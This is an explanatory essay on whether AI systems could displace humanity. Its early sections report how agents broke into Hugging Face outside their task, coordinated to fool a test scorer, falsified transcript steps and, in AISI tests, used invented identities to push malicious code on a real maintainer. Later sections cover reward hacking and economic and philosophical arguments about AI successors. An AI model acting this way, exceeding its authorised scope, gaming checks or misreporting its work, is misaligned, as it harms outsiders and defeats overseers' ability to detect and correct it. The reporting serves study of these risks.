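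Ignorance does not explain the intrusion well, because many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues read samples of this reasoning, which the models write out before they act. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because that would be unethical, but carried on with the intrusion. In the transcripts they checked for this, the investigators found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the test.

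The agents were pursuing a passing mark rather than the tasks they were given. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail, so they were not being over-zealous about the task when they used other methods.

OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The investigators had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

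| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of them and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely and found the two motives hard to tell apart. The disagreement still matters because a stolen solution gets an agent through one task, while a method for fooling the scorer would work for every agent on every task. Looking for such a method is therefore a larger and longer project.

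The agents' project to fool the scorer counts as an agenda of their own, even if its goals were purely instrumental. It lasted for days, agents that were about to stop handed their work on to others, and nobody at OpenAI had asked for it or would have approved. It is not evidence of a new final goal, since nearly everything the agents did can be traced back to passing the test. The people who said the agents were only trying to pass were right about the motive but wrong to think that this settled the matter. An agent can form an agenda of its own while only trying to do well at its job, as a sales agent does if it hides complaints to raise revenue.

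Some conduct is harder to explain as an attempt to pass. Agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. Some recruited volunteers, looking for those with little computing budget left and pressing them to keep their promises. One volunteer that still had a very large budget hesitated to throw its chance away, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after observing that its prospects might be close to zero anyway.

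Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag obtained by the wrong method and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. That does not explain why they volunteered, which was probably because OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official teamwork tool. OpenAI believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. This explanation assumes less than loyalty among machines would, and it fits the table, in which helping other agents is the least common motive. Such a habit can still become a goal that nobody intended.

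Two-thirds of the labelled agents showed an interest in infrastructure or login details, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But their interest seems to have been limited. The main coordinator sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the machines that ran the test. When they found none, the coordinator appears to have lost interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. An agent that wanted power for whatever might come up later would have had a reason to keep its access.

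### How the agents learned to cheat

Reward hacking is earning a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found many examples. One agent had to recreate a program it could not see, and could test its version only by comparing outputs. It obtained the hidden program, copied it and received the reward. Another had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, although the site had no way to set one. It took control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded.

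This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that led to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. As with the warehouse robot that went to the door, engineers rewarded an outcome, and the system learned to achieve it in a way they had not considered and would have rejected.

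The evidence is weaker because OpenAI was looking back at training it already knew had ended badly. The rise also does not prove that the faulty rewards caused the later attack. To show that, someone would have to train a second model the same way but without those rewards, then give it the same impossible tasks.

Training also made the agents persistent, which OpenAI intended because difficult work takes a long time. They rarely gave up on a task, and many ran for several days. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to find and join the message board. This is good evidence that some AI systems already pursue goals over long periods (step 1), if a few days count as long. Customers also pay for persistence, so developers can't simply remove it.

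The agents' instructions also greatly affected their behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its ExploitGym task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The company was testing its own model and calls some of these experiments preliminary. If the result holds up, it is evidence against the model having a fixed goal that it pursues regardless of instructions, and misbehaviour that instructions can reduce is easier to deal with.

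A hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs very large numbers of agents. It would still leave seven agents out of 700. Those seven might never have found one another, or might have given up, but a single agent started the main message board.

### The British tests

AISI's incident began on 25 July, less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, using simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

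In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not seen a clearer case of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

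Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21 per cent figure probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start behaving like this by itself. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so the nine runs were not independent.

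According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe there was no legitimate solution, so impossible tasks may have contributed, as they did at OpenAI. They can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, assuming that models trained to behave well would not need that instruction.

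A more serious doubt is whether the agent knew that the people were real. It had been working in a simulated network and may have thought the software project and its maintainer were part of the simulation. AISI says the evidence on this is mixed. If the agent did think so, it made a serious mistake but did not decide to harm real people. The agents at OpenAI have less of this excuse, since many of them wrote that they were allowed to attack certain targets but not Hugging Face.

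### Whether stories about hostile AI make AI hostile

Language models learn from human writing, a good deal of which is about machines that turn on people. A model that learns from such texts what an AI is like might behave that way itself. This would be another way for an AI to acquire goals that nobody intended, and people who write about the danger could be adding to it.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most material about AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each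 model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action, such as avoiding shutdown, was misaligned but useful for many goals. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI itself.

The added documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers left out the other situations to see whether any effect would extend to them.

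| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations held out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The texts about hostile AI had little effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent on questions that matched the documents, and did not raise it on other questions. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so both figures may mean only that these models had no settled tendency either way. The texts about well-behaved AI greatly reduced the rate, and the effect extended to situations that the documents had not covered. Removing text about AI also reduced the rate, but by less.

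Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, so that it answers helpfully and refuses harmful requests. After this further training, the model first trained on the hostile texts made fewer misaligned choices than the one first trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has already learned to represent it clearly. They also report that other ways of adding hostile texts did have a lasting effect.

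Choosing between two written options is very different from working for days with real tools. The two models behind the attack on Hugging Face would probably have chosen the honest option in most such questions, since several of their agents wrote during the attack that what they were doing was wrong. The experiment supports the view that training text shapes what a model treats as normal conduct for an AI, but it gives little support to the fear that people who warn about hostile AI are causing it.

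### Whether people could still correct the systems

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents sooner. OpenAI's account gives the dates:

- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared piece of software. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
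- On 8 July, agents built a new message board. The research model had been in training while earlier boards existed.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out on the 13th and disclosed the break-in on the 16th.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems. The next day it connected this with Hugging Face and began to contain it.

OpenAI's repairs in early July removed one message board from the agents' environment but didn't change the model, so the agents still tended to build such boards. About a day after OpenAI resumed testing, they were communicating again. Most of the agents in the attack stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended them. Nobody shut them down in response to the attack, which OpenAI didn't detect for another week.

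Even so, OpenAI could still stop the model, and did. It deactivated the research model and cut off access even for its own researchers. AISI acted faster, ending every run within an hour of an alert on the morning of 28 July, though by then its agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. In both cases people could still correct the agents, but they had failed to notice what the agents were doing, and human control is of little use until someone knows it is needed.

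The agents tried to hide what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found falsified steps in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, though they cannot exclude others that were better hidden. In the reasoning they read, the agents always aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people, and OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to get round human reviewers. This is reassuring about what the agents wanted in July, but less so about what similar agents could do if they expected a person to read the record.

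The two reports also differ on the extent of the falsification. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true if the company keeps more than one record, in which case investigators need to know which one they received.

The investigation depended on AI as well. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and no one could have read them all in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one summary it did not make clear that the agent's conduct was plainly malicious. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed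 if it had lied. They could have refused its help, but they would have learned much less.

### What the systems still need from people

Present systems give the argument least support on self-maintenance (step 4). The agents in July had limited computing time and ran on computers that other people owned, powered and could turn off. The message board grew because OpenAI kept launching new agents that found it, not because existing agents created new ones. At AISI, agents explored the test environment, but AISI found no attempt to break out of it or attack the institute's own systems.

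The agents left notes, tools and instructions that outlasted them, and other agents picked these up and improved them. Another group of agents rediscovered the OpenAI board after 13 July and adopted some of its customs, including a way of signing messages to prove who had sent them. Such material can improve as it passes from one group to the next, but an outside organisation still has to start each new group of agents.

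None of the agents came close to meeting Roden's test of independence, which requires a system to act and replicate outside the human network. Even an agent that had moved to stolen computers would need people to generate electricity, replace failed parts and make chips, because no AI system today can do all of this for itself. People could therefore end any present system by withholding what it needs, if they knew where it was running and could agree to do so.

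Machines have come further in designing other machines, the ability on which Good's intelligence explosion depends. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of this explosion may already be visible, because programs that write code now do crucial work in building AI. They also report the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. This reply applies especially to self-maintenance, because a program that writes excellent code for its successor still hasn't built the data centre where the successor will run.

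How long this dependence will last can only be forecast. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that estimates have since become much shorter. Those tasks would have to include much of the mining, building and repair for which machines now need people. But AI able to do this work would not control the mines and workshops unless people handed them over or lost them.

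### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

The five risks that the experts thought most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. AI systems that pursue goals of their own were not among them. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years, and competition 16.6 per cent. Even with practical precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent for each of the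 24 risks.

Despite the ranking, the experts may have been concerned about unwanted goals. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception and the ability of AI systems to spread themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a system whose goals conflict with people's. An expert worried about a deceptive AI with an agenda could have chosen that category. Competition between developers could also make such an AI more likely, because it gives them a reason to release systems before they are safe.

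The survey's percentages are for catastrophes, which included, for example, events causing more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. A cyberattack that closed the banks for a month might cost that much and still leave people in charge. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent. That figure is lower, even though it covers a much longer period, because extinction is a far more extreme outcome.

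The answers also record what the experts believed, not how often anything has happened, and small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent. The experts answered more than six months before the incidents of July 2026, in which hundreds of agents organised themselves. Those incidents might have changed some minds about unwanted goals, but perhaps fewer about whether humans will end up with little part in what follows (step 5), because they have almost no bearing on that question.

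| Finding | Step it bears on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at OpenAI worked persistently for days (OpenAI) | 1, lasting goals | Strong for days; no evidence about longer periods |
| About 700 agents joined an attack that many of them knew was outside their task (Wijk and colleagues) | 2, unwanted goals | Strong for instrumental goals; no evidence of a new final goal |
| Cheating and probing increased during training (OpenAI) | 2, unwanted goals | Moderate; no comparison model |
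| Agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs (AISI) | 2, unwanted goals | Moderate; the runs influenced one another, and the agents may have thought the targets were simulated |
| Texts about hostile AI had a small effect, texts about well-behaved AI a large one (Tice and colleagues) | 2, unwanted goals | Weak for the harm, moderate for the benefit; small models and written choices only |
| OpenAI took eight days to detect the attack, then shut the model down (OpenAI) | 3, loss of correction | Strong that oversight can fail for days; no evidence of permanent loss |
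| Agents falsified steps in about 7 per cent of transcripts (Wijk and colleagues) | 3, loss of correction | Moderate; small tests, aimed at a scorer and not at people |
| Agents depended on computers, power and launches that people supplied | 4, self-maintenance | Strong evidence that current systems do not meet this step |
| Experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent for all 24 risks (Saeri and colleagues) | 5, little human part | Weak; opinions about harms that fall far short of this outcome |

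## Whether humans could live alongside independent AI

Even if the first four steps of the argument had happened, and self-sustaining AI systems had agendas that people couldn't correct, people could go on living much as before unless the systems did something that displaced them. Writers often move from "AI follows its own path" to "humans are displaced" without explaining what the systems would do to cause this.

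Unstated premises are common in arguments about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76 per cent of the conclusions, the reasoning included at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The language models supplied the missing premises, so the figure depends partly on the models' inferences. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, not values. The missing premise here is also about causes, because it concerns what independent machines would do with the land, energy and materials that people need.

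### Four outcomes

- Displacement: people die out or lose what they live on, because independent AI uses it for something else.
- Coexistence: people and independent AI share the Earth, and people keep enough to live on.
- Departure: AI turns to resources elsewhere and leaves the Earth to people.
- Merger: people become part of the new line of beings, for example through brain implants or by copying their minds into computers.

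People could coexist with AI without controlling it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence could shape the world as a whole while weaker minds still made their own decisions. Everyone might then be alive and comfortable, but people would have little influence over the future (step 5). The outcomes can also overlap. AI might share the Earth with people for a century and then displace them, or some people might merge with machines while others refused.

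### Competition for resources

The usual argument for displacement starts from Bostrom's claim that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. People use both and are made of both, so an AI could displace them without disliking them, as long as it had another use for what they live on.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) disputes the common argument that AI wouldn't need the Earth because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky points out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and that Arnault doesn't give people $77 just because he can afford to.

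This refutes the argument from size, but it also shows how little concern for people would be enough to save them. An AI that valued their survival even a billionth as much as everything else it could do with the sunlight would leave Earth its share. So an AI would displace people only if it were almost completely indifferent to them, not just if it had strange goals. However, people left to themselves might build a rival superintelligence, and preventing that could matter much more to the AI than the sunlight. An AI with some concern for people might also prefer to change them, just as people who love dogs don't usually keep wolves.

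Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. He defends this by pointing to what developers reward. If OpenAI built an AI that ran away to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. He cites a hacking test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a weakness in the surrounding system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the hidden text o1 was meant to find.

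The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were even more persistent, but persistence at a task is not the same as seeking unlimited resources. Yudkowsky compares such systems to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn, but Stockfish stops when the game is over. He could reply that few real-world goals have an end as definite as checkmate, and that if an AI has a hundred goals, more energy will probably help with at least one of them. This is plausible, but like the assumption of indifference, it is a claim about what training will produce.

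### Useless and in the way

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that coexistence is implausible with any kind of posthuman, whether it began as an AI or as a person. Torres separates creating or becoming posthumans from replacing humanity with them. People who want only the former hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, and people who want both hold the replacement view. Torres thinks that the former would lead to the latter anyway, for these reasons:

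1. Posthumans would run the world.
2. Humans would be useless to them.
3. Humans would use up resources that posthumans could put to purposes they thought better.
4. Posthumans would not keep anything that was both useless and in the way.

The last premise is the most doubtful. People look after relatives who can no longer work, and they protect forests that would be worth more as farmland. But they have also wiped out many species they had nothing against. How posthumans would treat humans depends on what they cared about, which their power alone doesn't determine. The premise is especially doubtful for posthumans who were once human and might have unenhanced brothers and sisters.

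*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that people would be useless to a superintelligence. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that differ more than people do and use less energy. The page concludes that an AI would keep people only if they were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences.

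Someone can gain from trading with a person who is worse at every task. An accountant who types faster than her assistant may still employ him, because typing takes time she could spend on accounts. Defenders of coexistence hope that people could be useful to AI in the same way.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, she uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 she would need to make the hamburgers herself.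 The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of the 20 it would need to make the video.

The principle of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. A comment on *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the principle therefore assumes both sides can choose to be left alone. The principle does not rule out that one side could do even better by killing the other and taking its property.

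Even trade that benefits both sides can leave one of them starving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman owns no land and needs 3 dollars a day for food. She can write ten reports a day or tend four gardens. An AI could write a report for 2 cents and tend a garden for 10 cents, so it would pay her at most 20 cents a day for reports or 40 cents for gardens. She has a comparative advantage in gardening. If the AI pays her 30 cents a day to garden, it saves 10 cents and she earns 30 cents she wouldn't otherwise have, but that is only a tenth of what she needs for food.

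Now suppose another woman owns a plot that feeds five people and brings in 15 dollars a day. An AI could make 50 dollars a day there by covering the plot with computers and solar panels. As long as she can refuse to sell, she can rent it out for, say, 40 dollars and be much better off. She is protected by her right to the land rather than by her skills, because if the AI could seize the plot without penalty, it would save the whole rent, far more than the 10 cents it could save by hiring her as a gardener.

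The gardener, who owns no land, suffers even if the AI respects property. If every similar plot could be rented for 50 dollars a day, farmers would grow food only if it earned at least that much, so feeding one person would cost at least 10 dollars a day. She could not pay that, although the landowner could.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point about land with Native Americans, whose labour, he says, was not necessarily more profitable to European colonists than their land. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* objects to the claim that the two groups traded little, but the colonists took the land anyway, so trade was not enough to protect its owners. Yudkowsky's other example is the horse, which could be worth less than its hay once there were cars. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before.

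### Wages when land is fixed

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers at every task. In his model, total output is

Y = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>, with a + b + c = 1

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI labour), K is equipment and W is land. The exponents are positive and set how much each input matters. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If labour and equipment both grow k-fold while land stays the same, this model multiplies the wage by k<sup>−c</sup>. If c is 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase cuts the wage to about half. Technology would have to double output from the same inputs just to keep the wage where it was.

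Barnett thinks technology could grow faster than this for many years, but not for ever, so wages might rise at first. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10<sup>129</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before AI, wages could not stay below what people need to live, because starvation would reduce the number of workers until wages recovered. If AI can do all the work, the minimum is instead the cost of running an AI, which could be much less. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

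His model depends on AI being a full substitute for human labour. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and trade with it. The essay acknowledges that this is not a mathematical proof and that work might not pay enough to buy food. It also argues that people who own AIs will spend their gains on things other people make. This may be good reason for optimism about today's companies, but an independent AI would have no human owner to spend the money.

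Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that people will keep a role because they are limited by time and AI is limited by computing power. An AI would have reason to leave some work to people and use its computing power elsewhere. This holds as long as the AI can't easily get more computing power. An AI with its own chip factories could use the land and energy that support a worker to build and run more computers.

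Barnett says low wages need not mean poverty, because people could live on dividends, state payments or charity. All three would depend on AI respecting human property, human governments or human needs, so trade alone would not be enough.

### Other reasons to keep people

The biophysicist Gregory Stock offers a more cheerful argument in a 2026 book extract, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*. He imagines a "middling AI" that wants human labour and makes people think that serving it is their own idea. It gets them to build power stations, make chips and dig up rare minerals, a job too messy for robots. Stock notes that people already do all of this, and asks why any intelligent AI would want to get rid of such cheap and willing servants.

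This explains why a machine that depends on people would keep them, but not why an independent one would. Stock describes how an AI could become independent when he imagines one that wants people gone. It waits a century while they connect it to everything and train robots to do every human job. Then it switches itself off, and the world goes dark. By then the robots could also have replaced the people who serve the AI. Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios, but his story shows how people could serve an AI so well that it no longer needs them.

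The economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that surprisingly weak conditions would keep even a greedy superintelligence from taking everything. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how badly each AI can treat them. If a single AI rules everyone, it has a stake in everything they produce, so it has reason to keep them productive. If the AI has no long-term stake, people can withhold future production, which gives it a reason to trade on credit instead of stealing.

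In all three cases, what people produce must be worth more to the AI than what it could get by replacing them. The AI in the land example would gain 50 dollars a day from the plot, which is more than it could collect from a gardener whose work is worth 40 cents. Competition between AIs might not help her, because they might compete for her land rather than her labour.

Heylighen expects humans and AI to cooperate, partly because he thinks intelligent agents need many aims rather than one. He also argues that natural selection gave living things an urge to compete for resources, and that AI lacks this urge. He expects people and AI to form a "Global Brain", a worldwide network in which each makes up for the other's limits. People would contribute what they learn by acting in the physical world, which no AI could learn just by thinking.

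Having many aims doesn't guarantee restraint, since people have many aims and don't always show restraint. Heylighen expects AI to be peaceful because it lacks the urge to acquire resources, which he traces to the need of living things to maintain themselves. His reasoning applies only to AI that depends on people. An AI that ran its own mines and power stations would have to maintain itself too, and if such AIs copied themselves and competed, natural selection could give them the same urge.

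### Law and mutual restraint

Law could protect people whose work was worth very little. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* discusses a defender of the comparative advantage argument who accepts that AI might make energy so expensive that people couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by limiting or taxing AI. The essay notes that this reply no longer relies on comparative advantage.

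Governments could impose such limits only on AI they still had some power over. With an independent AI, the law would have to rest on mutual restraint, with each side following the rules because it would lose more than it gained by breaking them. A group of AIs might want their property to be safe from one another, and worry that whoever robbed people would later rob other AIs. But they could also agree on rules that protected only AIs, much as colonists often respected one another's title to land they had taken from somebody else.

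People would have to show restraint too. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, argues that writers who want to hand power to benevolent AI haven't thought enough about the transition, given that almost nobody outside their circle wants the handover. Torres cites no survey to show that so few people want it. But if even a few governments kept trying to destroy the machines, the machines would have a new reason to disarm those governments.

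### Departure

Stock also suggests that AI would rather live in space. Computers work well in a cold vacuum and badly in water, so a wet planet has little to offer them apart from people and the materials people extract. People could then keep the Earth because AI had somewhere better to go.

An AI that moved into space and left the Earth alone could still take the planet's sunlight. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. The ultimate limit on computation depends on energy, most of which is locked up in mass, so an AI that wanted as much computing power as possible would have good reason to start with the Sun. Moving away would therefore protect people only if the AI went much further than the Sun or cared enough to leave a gap in its collectors for the Earth's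 sunlight.

Even a friendly departure could do harm if people had come to depend on AI to run their farms, hospitals and power grids.

### Merger

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for merging with AI in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because people and machines would then be on one team and care about each other. He thought the merge might involve electrodes in the brain, or just a close friendship with a chatbot. The newsletter Hyperdimensional similarly argues that people will find it hard to keep their grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster.

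Merging with AI avoids a conflict between humans and machines only if nearly everyone does it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) doubts that the rich would let everyone else merge. People who couldn't or wouldn't merge would then live alongside beings far more capable than they are, and Torres's argument that people would be useless and in the way would apply to them.

Even people who merge with machines would not necessarily control them. Altman wrote that the merge had already begun, citing phones that direct what people do and social media feeds that determine how they feel. He also said he had found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him toward. In these examples, people have less control over machines as they become more closely connected to them.

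Suppose a surgeon has an implant that suggests where to cut. If she can overrule it, retrain it or have it removed, she still directs it. Now suppose the implant also adjusts her feelings so that she always likes its suggestions. She could still have it removed, but she would never want to. Merging with AI extends human direction in the first case but ends it in the second, even though she keeps all her legal rights.

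In 2016 Altman called copying a mind into a computer the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it, The Nation reports. But whoever owned the computer might be able to change what the copied person wanted. The Nation also argues that such people would be a new species. Under Roden's definition, they would still belong to the Wide Human as long as they depended on human society and contributed to it. They could therefore be part of human civilisation even if *Homo sapiens* had died out.

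### The biological bootloader

In *The Merge*, Altman wrote that people would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands control to it. Altman hoped to avoid that outcome. By May 2026 he was saying that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

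On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres collected some of the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species.

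The post doesn't say what happens to people once superintelligence has spread, though those readings are natural, especially after Altman's use of the phrase. It could equally describe displacement, departure, since the superintelligence goes to the stars, or coexistence with whatever stays behind. It is also compatible with merger, if some of the minds that leave were once human. The bootloader metaphor doesn't settle the matter, because a bootloader normally stays on the computer after it has run.

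Torres warns that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate machines but hope to become digital beings themselves. Because they count their future digital selves as part of humanity, they can sincerely say that they don't want AI to replace it. Torres doesn't count those digital selves as human, and expects everyone who stays biological to die out. An engineer who promises that humanity will survive may therefore mean that biological humans will still exist, or only that digital beings who remember being human will.

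## Whether AI successors would be worth having

AI successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. People who argue about it often mix up three claims:

- The forecast: AI will take humanity's place.
- The permission: people may rightly let this happen.
- The recommendation: people ought to bring it about.

Predicting that AI will replace people does not make someone a successionist. A person can expect this and still try to prevent it, just as a doctor can predict a patient's death without approving of it. A person can also believe that replacement would be permissible and still prefer a human future.

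"Taking humanity's place" is also ambiguous, since AI might run the world while people live on, or there might be no people left. Torres's distinction between creating posthumans and replacing humanity with them is useful here because several arguments for successionism support only creating them.

### Who wants successors

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession to AI is "inevitable", that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist.

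Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, holds events about what he calls a "worthy successor". In a 2025 WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, he describes the series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". He told a New York symposium in September 2025 that humanity is a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, meaning the capacity for experience and moral value. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

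The AI successor Faggella describes would therefore have to be powerful, wise and conscious. But his test depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, which leaves open whose preference counts and how that person could tell wisdom from a good imitation of it.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), reporter Sigal Samuel's account of the symposium, also describes effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Samuel argues that successionism is no longer a fringe view, because people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to say that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Landymore, in *Top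 AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that the author David A. Price calls the people in the industry who accept such an outcome "cheerful apocalyptics", but none of these reports gives their number.

### Better lives, and more of them

The most careful argument for the recommendation comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It runs roughly as follows:

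1. People will be able to make artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to make these minds without human failings such as cruelty and ageing.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial beings.
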